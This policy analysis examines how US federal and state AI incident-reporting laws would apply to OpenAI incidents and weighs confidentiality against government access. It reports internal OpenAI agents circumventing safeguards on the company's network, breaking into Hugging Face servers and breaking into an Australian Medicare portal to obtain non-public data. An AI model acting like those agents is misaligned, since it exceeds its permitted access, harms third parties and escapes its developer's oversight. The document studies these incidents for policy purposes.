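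OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the incident, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Without its injury requirement for loss of control, SB 53 would have covered this incident without making every security breach reportable.

**New York.** The state's definition resembles California's on both points, so the same argument would probably arise there. In either state, officials might learn of the incident only from OpenAI's next summary of internal risks, possibly months later.

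### When the reports would have been due

OpenAI's deadline depends on when it learned enough about the incident to have to report it. Under H.R. 9477, the reporting period starts when the developer knows or reasonably believes that reportable activity has occurred. The FRONTIER Act uses a similar reasonable-belief test, while California counts from discovery of the incident. The table gives the deadline for each of three possible starting dates.

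| Law | Ordinary deadline | Clock starts 27 June | Clock starts 5 July | Clock starts 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9477 | 7 days | 4 July | 12 July | 27 July |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | 30 June | 8 July | 23 July |
| California SB 53 | 15 days | 12 July | 20 July | 4 August |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | 30 June | 8 July | 23 July |

If the reportable event is the attack on Hugging Face, the report would most naturally be due on 20 July, since nobody was injured. But H.R. 9477 also covers agents that circumvent safeguards on the developer's own network, even without an outside victim, and OpenAI's responders saw signs of that on 27 June. A report due on 4 July would have reached Commerce a week before the break-in. It might not have prevented anything, since OpenAI still thought it could safely continue testing, but an outside official might have asked why the run was still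 going.

OpenAI's best argument for a later date is that its staff saw only agents misbehaving in a hacking test and reasonably thought the exclusion applied. The late-May observations weaken this argument because they came before the June test. OpenAI also says that the leaders who handled the July response did not recognize the significance of the messages between agents. That may be true, but courts usually attribute to a company what its employees learn while doing their jobs. Otherwise, a company could delay its deadline by keeping its managers uninformed.

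If the reporting period under H.R. 9477 began on 27 June, a report from OpenAI on 21 July would be 17 days late, and the maximum penalty would be $34 million. If the period began on 20 July, the same report would be six days early.

The FRONTIER Act's 24-hour deadline for emergency reports to law enforcement probably would not have applied, because nothing in OpenAI's account suggests an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. For the same reason, California's 24-hour deadline for reports to whichever public authority is appropriate probably would not have applied either.

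H.R. 9477 would require developers to quickly report any imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, physical or otherwise, with the exact deadline set by Commerce. On 20 July the agents had only just stopped attacking OpenAI's own systems, so the risk was arguably ongoing. If OpenAI had reported on 21 July, Commerce would have had 48 hours from receipt, until 23 July, to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs.

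The rule for less urgent reports looks like a drafting mistake. Commerce must inform Congress within 30 days of receiving a report under "paragraph (2)", which in that subsection covers only supplemental reports. Read literally, the rule could leave Congress unaware of a less urgent incident if the developer's first report was complete. The drafters probably meant to cover every report, and should amend the text to make that clear.

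### Five questions about the report

Suppose that the incident was reportable under all four laws and that OpenAI filed a full report under each on 21 July. Each report explains the 27 June decision to let the test continue.

| Question | H.R. 9477 (bill) | FRONTIER Act (bill) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the public obtain the report? | No | Possibly parts of it | No | No |
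| Can the government use it to penalise OpenAI? | Only for breaking the reporting law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can the FBI use it? | Yes, but not to bring a case against OpenAI | Yes, if its agents have a specific need to know | Yes, if the state forwards it | Yes, if the state forwards it |
| Can the NSA receive it? | Yes, if Commerce considers it appropriate | Unclear; no express sharing power | Yes, if the state forwards it | Yes, if the state forwards it |
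| Can officials tell Hugging Face? | Probably the basic facts; no duty to | Unclear; no duty to | Unclear; no duty to | Unclear; no duty to |

The FBI's answer means less than it seems to, because no human hacker carried out this attack. The obvious subjects of an investigation are OpenAI and its staff. Merken and Scarcella explain that the Justice Department could argue that a company recklessly or knowingly allowed its AI system to commit a crime. But the main federal hacking offences require intentional or knowing conduct, which would be difficult to prove against people who did not know what their AI agents were doing. Under H.R. 9477, the FBI could not use the report to try to prove such conduct against the company, though it could use the report against an individual manager.

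The NSA has a clearer reason to want the report, because it describes flaws in real software and a model that can find more of them. Commerce could send it under H.R. 9477. Under the FRONTIER Act, an analyst would have to show a specific need to know and some legal authority for the transfer. The two sides could easily disagree about whether studying the flaws for spying was a sufficient need.

### Penalties against OpenAI

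The laws differ most on whether a government could use the report to punish OpenAI. Under the FRONTIER Act, the decision of 27 June could be used as evidence in a lawsuit if OpenAI's safety framework had promised to halt tests after such an alert. California and New York could also use the report against OpenAI. H.R. 9477 would let the government penalise OpenAI for a late or incomplete report, but not use the report to punish it for letting the test continue.

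California's case against OpenAI shows how enforcement can proceed without any such report. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation and then subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026). In November, he sued the company (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). The suit accuses OpenAI of making agents without adequate safeguards and monitoring (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026).

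H.R. 9477 would probably not have stopped that suit. California could point to its own subpoena and OpenAI's public statement of 21 July as independent sources. The state would never have seen the federal report, so it could easily show that its evidence came from elsewhere.

The bill puts developers that are open with the public at a disadvantage. OpenAI published a detailed account, which gave every prosecutor and plaintiff an independent source. A developer that sent the same account to Commerce and published nothing would keep more of the bill's protection. Complete silence might not have worked for long here, because Hugging Face had already announced the breach, but it could work when the victim never discovers who was responsible.

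If OpenAI had published nothing, states' access to information would have depended much more on which law the company reported under. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes 15 states asking the company for answers. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could have shared the incident report with any of those states' attorneys general who had opted in. H.R. 9477 has no provision for sharing it with states.

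### Public access to a report

Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could probably use Exemption 4 to withhold the description of OpenAI's research network, but perhaps not the dates of the attack or the number of servers affected. OpenAI has since published many of those details on its website, and a company generally cannot claim that information it has published is confidential.

SB 53 exempts "a report of a critical safety incident" from California's public records law, so the protection depends on whether the incident was reportable. If Cal OES is right that the hack did not qualify, a report that OpenAI filed out of caution would not literally fit the exemption, and the office would need another one to withhold it. A developer that reports when unsure therefore risks filing a report that SB 53 does not protect.

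H.R. 9477 has a similar problem. It protects information submitted "under this section", but a court might decide that the section never required OpenAI to submit the report because the test exclusion applied. Both laws could solve this by adding one sentence that protects any report a developer files with a reasonable belief that the law requires it.

### Telling Hugging Face

None of the four laws expressly requires officials to tell the victim. In this case, OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it made the connection. Hugging Face already knew about the break-in, but it could investigate better once it knew where the agents had come from. On 17 July, OpenAI had asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. Three days later, the companies compared evidence and found that they were probably investigating the same attack.

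If OpenAI had refused to tell Hugging Face about the intrusion, Commerce would have had a harder decision. H.R. 9477's sharing clause does not cover sharing with companies, but its safety exception probably allows Commerce to warn Hugging Face. Commerce could tell the company which of its servers the agents had entered and what they had taken. Because of the Trade Secrets Act, Commerce should leave out how OpenAI trains or monitors its models.

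The FRONTIER Act's need-to-know rule refers to "personnel", which most naturally means people working for the government, though Hugging Face's security staff need some of the facts. The rule restricts access to reports but does not mention facts that an official repeats in a phone call. A cautious official might therefore refuse to call Hugging Face, while a less cautious one might disclose much of the report.

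The provisions that let California and New York officials forward information do not mention private companies. Neither state's law clearly forbids a short warning to Hugging Face, but giving the company the whole document might weaken the state's later claim that the document was confidential.

Hugging Face is also a potential plaintiff. H.R. 9477 would stop it from using the report in a lawsuit against OpenAI, even if Commerce gave it a copy. Hugging Face could still use its own server records. The other three laws have no such bar, so a developer might object to a warning under those laws even if it had no trade secret to protect.

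Congress and the states could avoid much of this by requiring the developer to notify any company that its model has broken into, within 24 hours of identifying the company. If the developer failed to notify the victim, the agency could pass on the facts the victim needs to secure its systems. The notice would not have to include the developer's analysis of its own mistakes, which the developer would most want to keep confidential and which is least useful to the victim in an emergency.

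## Weighing government knowledge against developer confidentiality

Drafters of a reporting law must decide how much protection to give developers for what they report. Stronger protection may lead developers to report more often and more frankly. But a use restriction limits what officials can do with a report, and a secrecy rule limits what the public learns from it. The right balance depends partly on how many more incidents developers would report if the government promised not to use the reports against them, which nobody has measured for AI.

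### Evidence from other industries

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) is the broadest comparison, covering incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Wei and Heim used earlier research to identify seven ways in which reporting systems differ, such as whether reporting is mandatory and what the recipient does with a report, then compared systems from the nine industries. This method can show which designs are common and what people in each industry think of them, but not how many extra reports a particular protection produces.

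Wei and Heim found that few systems are meant both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because the two goals tend to need opposite designs. A company is unlikely to volunteer its mistakes to an agency that may fine it for them. Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both goals may need a separate system for each.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System is the best-known system designed for learning. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and removes details that identify the sender. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), may not use a report, or information derived from it, in an enforcement action unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. H.R. 9477 has no equally clear ban on using derived information, so it is uncertain whether agencies could follow leads from the information it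 covers.

A pilot who reports a violation to NASA has only limited immunity if the FAA learns of it in another way. The agency can still find that the pilot broke the rules, and it will waive the penalty only if the pilot filed the report within 10 days, acted inadvertently and had no violation in the previous five years.

The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, including information that was not available elsewhere, according to Wei and Heim. But nobody knows how many of those reports depended on the immunity. Pilots may also have reported because they trusted NASA, valued the anonymity or wanted to help other pilots.

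The railroads copied the system with much less success. NASA runs their version too, but only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies had joined by 2022, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. The share of workers covered could be quite different, since railroad companies vary greatly in size. Still, the low figure suggests that a neutral host and confidentiality are not enough to attract companies that see little benefit in taking part.

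A 2005 survey that Wei and Heim cite found that 72% of physicians would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from discovery in lawsuits. This is the most direct evidence that legal protection matters, but the survey covers only what physicians said they would do, and it doesn't measure how many more incidents they would report.

However, a system that punishes companies may prevent harm even if it makes their reports less frank. Wei and Heim also describe a 2023 study of state laws that require companies to report data breaches to attorneys general, who can take the companies to court. These laws reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies that expected scrutiny took better care of their data.

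The 2015 cybersecurity law offers a different kind of protection by shielding companies from lawsuits and public-records requests over the threat information they share. In 2024, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that sharing through CISA's automated system had fallen to its lowest level since 2017. The law's protections had not changed, so something else must explain the fall, and the inspector general pointed to the loss of an important contributor and CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting others. Companies might have shared even less without the protections, and they can also share through other channels, so the audit doesn't prove that the protections were useless.

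### Why the evidence does not settle the matter for AI

Pilots and doctors decide for themselves whether to report, and they often fear losing a licence or a job. A frontier developer decides as a company, with lawyers who can compare the penalty for not reporting with the likely cost of a lawsuit. The cybersecurity law does deal with companies, but a company that shares the address of an attacker's server reveals little about its own mistakes, whereas an AI incident report can amount to an admission of fault.

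Anonymity is also harder to provide for AI developers than for pilots. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands by removing a name and a flight number. If only five companies could have built the model in a report, a description of what the model did may identify the developer.

The small number of companies would also make a new law's effect hard to measure. Suppose seven developers file 20 reports in the year before Congress adds a use restriction and 35 in the year after. The increase might have come from one company installing better monitoring, or from models becoming more capable of causing trouble. Commerce could learn more by checking what share of the incidents that came to light in other ways had also been reported to it. Researchers have estimated this share for collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, with 91% reported to the FAA.

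Wei and Heim doubt that the FAA's voluntary systems are a good model for AI. Competition discourages AI developers from sharing technical information, and unions help run some of the FAA's programmes but barely exist in the AI industry. The FAA also works very closely with airlines, and a similar relationship with AI companies could let the industry capture its regulator. Their study excludes security incidents such as the theft of model weights, which are among the most sensitive events that the AI bills cover.

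### A calculation with invented numbers

A drafter considering confidentiality protection would need to know how many more incidents developers would report with it and how much less useful each report would be. Suppose 100 reportable incidents happen in a year, and developers report 50 without protection and 80 with it. Let an unrestricted report be worth 1 to the government and a protected report some fraction *r*, because officials can do less with it.

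The unrestricted reports are worth 50 in total, and the protected ones are worth 80 × *r*. Protection yields more only if *r* exceeds 50 ÷ 80, or 0.625. Each protected report must therefore keep more than 62.5% of the value of an unrestricted one.

Whether a use restriction leaves the government better off depends on what it wants the reports for. The restriction barely affects an engineer who plans to warn other developers, but it may make a report nearly useless to a lawyer who wants to sue the company that filed it. Suppose the government would receive 80 reports with the restriction and 50 without it. If 70% of a report's value comes from preventing the next incident and 30% from enforcement, and the restriction removes only the enforcement value, the 80 restricted reports are worth as much as 56 unrestricted ones, which is better than 50. If the split is even, they are worth only 40.

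The threshold also changes with the kind of incident. The numbers in this table are invented too:

| Kind of incident | Reported without protection | Reported with protection | Share of value a protected report must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that would become public anyway | 75 of 100 | 80 of 100 | More than 93.75% |
| All incidents together | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 | More than 62.5% |
| Near misses that only the developer knows about | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 | More than 25% |

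Protection makes the most sense when developers would otherwise be unlikely to report. If the public would soon hear about an incident, or if heavy fines already make companies report it, protection adds few reports but still limits how agencies can use all of them. Near misses are the opposite case, and they may be very common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also found that researchers generally agree that organisations should not punish people who report their own near misses.

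The calculation assumes that the 30 extra reports are as useful as the first 50. If they describe trivial faults and are worth half as much, *r* must exceed about 77%, but if they describe the incidents that companies were most anxious to hide and are worth twice as much, 45.5% is enough. Protection could also make every report more candid. A report that includes an engineer's early guess about the cause might be worth more to a safety team than an unrestricted report that lawyers had edited, so *r* could exceed 100% for safety work.

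Deterrence is a more serious omission. Suppose developers become less careful because they expect fewer penalties, and incidents rise from 100 to 120. If they still report 80% of them, the government receives 96 reports. At 70% of full value, those are worth about as much as 67 full-value reports, compared with 56 when there were only 100 incidents. The result looks like an improvement even though there were 20 more incidents. A drafter should therefore ask whether protection would reduce total harm, and consider the number of reports as only one part of the answer. Protection could also help prevent incidents through the lessons learned from reports.

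The calculation also counts only the value to the government. Customers choosing a model, researchers studying failures and people injured by a model may get nothing from 80 reports that only officials can read.

### The Medicare breach and the cost of learning late

OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website shows what a government can lose when it learns of an incident late. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that, after failing to get non-public data from one government institute, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

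OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, about the breach on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The company found the breach while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face incident. Its security team had documented it by 12 August, so OpenAI knew about it for at least 29 days before telling the agency. OpenAI said it had meant to give a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response.

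Richard Marles, then the acting prime minister, called the delay utterly unacceptable but the impact relatively minor. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that the agent had reached only aggregated medical statistics and no individual's medical data.

The flaw was more worrying than the data. It let an outsider run commands on the server without a private account or password, and for 12 weeks the agency had no warning from OpenAI about it. A criminal could have found it in that time. A two-sentence notice on 13 August would have let the agency start checking the server four weeks earlier.

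The government then lost more time. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first looked at the email about 36 hours later. Information Age reports that the prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it for nine days. A reporting duty would have achieved little if the report had gone to the same inbox, so a reporting law also needs to fund a channel that trained staff monitor at all times.

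OpenAI's explanation suggests that a deadline would have helped more than confidentiality. If H.R. 9477 had been in force and covered the breach, its seven-day reporting period would have ended by 19 August, and OpenAI could have sent incomplete findings and corrected them later. A use restriction might have made the company more willing to do so, but it did not mention fear of punishment in its public explanation. Under the bill, the report would have gone to the US Commerce Department, which would have had no express power to pass it to Australia.

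### The requests for the federal review framework

Secrecy also has drawbacks, as the dispute over the White House's framework for reviewing AI models shows. Under Executive Order 14409, officials help decide who gets a powerful model before its release. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that only participating companies would see the framework's details, which left outside researchers and American allies unsure how the reviews would work.

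On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked several federal bodies for the framework's text, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the reviews. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) also sought the terms, members and legal basis of GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the administration launched in July. The group argued that the public can't judge whether officials are treating companies fairly without knowing the criteria, the participants or the law behind the decisions.

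Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government soon released 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", as Marcus (2026) put it in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, but on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 remaining records (60 pages). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides reached in September.

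Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of what it withheld:

| Record | Length | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 pages | 1 (national security), 3 (another secrecy law) and 5 (internal deliberations and legal advice) |
| A draft executive order that discusses legal authority | 7 pages | 5 |
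| 28 messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners cleared for early access | 46 pages | 1, 3 and 4 (confidential business information) |

The government says it derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists it received for national security purposes. Companies normally keep such lists secret. But early access to a frontier model is valuable, and officials helped decide who got it. The government is therefore using a company's confidential submission as a reason to hide a decision that officials helped make. Congress could avoid this by requiring the government to publish the partners' names some months after each model's release, when the list would reveal less about the developer's current business.

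The government's Exemption 3 argument for withholding the framework itself is weaker. It relies on the 2015 cybersecurity law, which protects threat information that companies share, but the framework is a set of rules for reviewing models. The government's national security claim could still succeed if the seven pages describe what the tests look for. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims by 6 November.

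Even if the government wins, the case shows why a drafter should separate what developers submit from the rules that officials apply to it. A company may share less if it expects the government to publish its submissions, but it has much less reason to object if the government publishes the procedure for reviewing them.

### What critics and supporters want

Industry critics worry most about how much information the government would collect. When the FRONTIER Act's audit rules were still in a discussion draft, Patrick Hedger of the technology trade group NetChoice said they could put trade secrets and private records at risk. According to the *Washington Examiner*'s "The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill" (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a safety group, replied that going without outside assessors would be riskier. Both could be right. Hedger's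 concern is a good reason to let assessors work at the developer's premises and take fewer copies away, but it doesn't show that the developer's claims should go unchecked.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argued in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that broad reporting duties could burden developers while producing information of little use, and that the reports could lead to lawsuits. He preferred to focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities.

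Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national incident database, answered that reporting reduces the legal risk, because a company that learned from incidents and made improvements has evidence that it acted reasonably. Her argument works for a company that fixed the fault promptly, but not for one whose report shows that managers ignored two warnings, and that company has the strongest reason to stay silent. The two disagree less about the burden of reporting than they appear to, because Jeanmarie would require reports only for serious events, such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and would keep reports of near misses voluntary.

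Safety advocates generally want the government to know more, and many accept that it would have to keep the information confidential. In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a memo for Americans for Responsible Innovation, Robusto argues that Congress should guarantee confidentiality by law and give the database to NIST, which does not regulate companies. Contributors could reveal their identity only to the database's staff. But NIST is part of the Commerce Department, and H.R. 9477 would let the Secretary of Commerce fine developers, so a company might reasonably doubt that NIST was as separate from the enforcers as NASA is from the FAA. Congress could reduce that doubt by barring NIST from giving developers' voluntary reports to the department's enforcement staff.

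The same group trusts companies much less on mandatory duties. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their own safety commitments, and must rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. These positions are consistent if the government runs two systems, as Wei and Heim suggest. Engineers could report near misses in confidence to one office, while another office inspected companies and punished violations. This arrangement becomes difficult when the same incident falls under both systems.

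In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend California's approach as a way to gather evidence. They argue that governments that regulate too early may entrench bad rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. California trusts companies to design their own safety practices and report on them, and gives public bodies the power to check. Singer and colleagues also want the state to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and they treat SB 53 as a first step.

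J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner that without federal workers to pursue violations, the rules are "just words on paper". Confidential reports are likewise of little use if the office that receives them doesn't have time to read most of them.

Transparency groups do not necessarily oppose safety reviews. Allen, writing for Protect Democracy, says that frontier models should undergo rigorous testing but that the public deserves to know how officials decide which ones companies may release. The left-right coalition that asked for the framework's text in September had more than two dozen members, according to Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026). Stan argues that keeping the framework secret gives the large companies, which have read it, an advantage over smaller rivals.

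Some people in the industry also think openness would help developers. Sean McGregor, who launched a public database of AI incidents, told Bloomberg Government that without good official statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm that the least responsible one causes. Ben Colman, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, warned that when companies hide security problems, hackers may be the only ones who know about them. But publishing a flaw before anyone has fixed it tells many more hackers about it, so much of the disagreement is about when to publish information and how much detail to include.

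### Middle courses

**Delayed publication** would keep a report secret while its release was dangerous, then publish a redacted version, perhaps 90 days after the developer fixed the fault. Software security has a similar custom. Google's Project Zero, for example, has long given manufacturers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing its details. The Medicare case ended similarly. On 23 November, about ten weeks after OpenAI's email, an Australian minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. The documents confirmed the nine-day delay inside the government, which officials might have preferred not to disclose.

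Some faults are never fully fixed, so the law would need a deadline, such as two years, after which officials would have to justify continued secrecy. It would also need to say whether a published version counts as an independent source. If so, a regulator could wait for publication and then use the facts against the developer. Otherwise, the public could read about a violation that the government was forbidden to punish. Congress could reasonably let the use restriction end on publication in cases of serious harm and keep it for near misses.

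**Aggregated reports**, the method California has chosen, combine many incidents and leave out the companies' names. From 1 January 2027, the state's Attorney General must publish an annual summary of whistleblower reports alongside Cal OES's summary of incidents, according to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*. SB 53's findings, as reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), describe public-facing information sharing as one of the key ways to increase transparency, so a report that gave only a total would fall short of the law's aims.

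Totals can also mislead. If reports rose from four to 12 in a year, AI might have become more dangerous, or developers might have become more honest. California's count may omit the Hugging Face attack, because Cal OES said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. A more useful summary would give the number of incidents by type, how long developers took to notice and report them, how many caused harm and what the government did in response. With so few developers, officials would have to merge some categories to avoid identifying a company, which would make the summary less informative.

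**Tiered access** gives different readers different amounts of detail. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a voluntary federal hub for incident reports, which would cost an estimated $10–25 million a year. Only government agencies would see sensitive details of AI systems, and the public would get a less detailed version. A company could see other contributors' redacted reports only if it let the hub share a redacted, anonymous copy of its own report with them.

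This gives companies a reason to report even without immunity, which might have helped the railroads' system. It suits a jailbreak that works on every model, because each developer wants to know whether its own model is vulnerable. It works less well for an embarrassing failure that only one company could have had, because rivals might recognise the company. A developer that expected to learn little from the others might decide that access was not worth that risk. Croxton and colleagues also want officials to minimise retribution against organisations that volunteer reports.

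**Conditional protection** would take the use restriction away from a developer that reported late or lied. Aviation already waives penalties only if the report meets the 10-day deadline and the violation was inadvertent. A developer that missed the deadline could still file a report, but the government could use it like any other document. The law should remove protection for a false statement only with proof that the developer knew it was false. Otherwise, developers would be afraid to include early guesses that might be wrong.

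If a developer loses all protection after seven days, it has less reason to report once the deadline passes. Protection that shrinks in stages would be better. A company that reported within seven days could get the full restriction. One that reported later but within 30 days could keep the report itself out of evidence, but agencies could follow leads from it. After 30 days, there would be no protection. If the Medicare breach had been reportable under such a rule, OpenAI's email of 10 September would have received only the weaker protection, because it came 29 days after the company's security team had documented the breach.

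The period should begin when the developer discovers the incident, or when a reasonably careful company would have discovered it. If it had begun on the day of the Medicare breach, even the weaker protection would have expired on 18 July, more than three weeks before the date by which OpenAI had documented its agent's actions.
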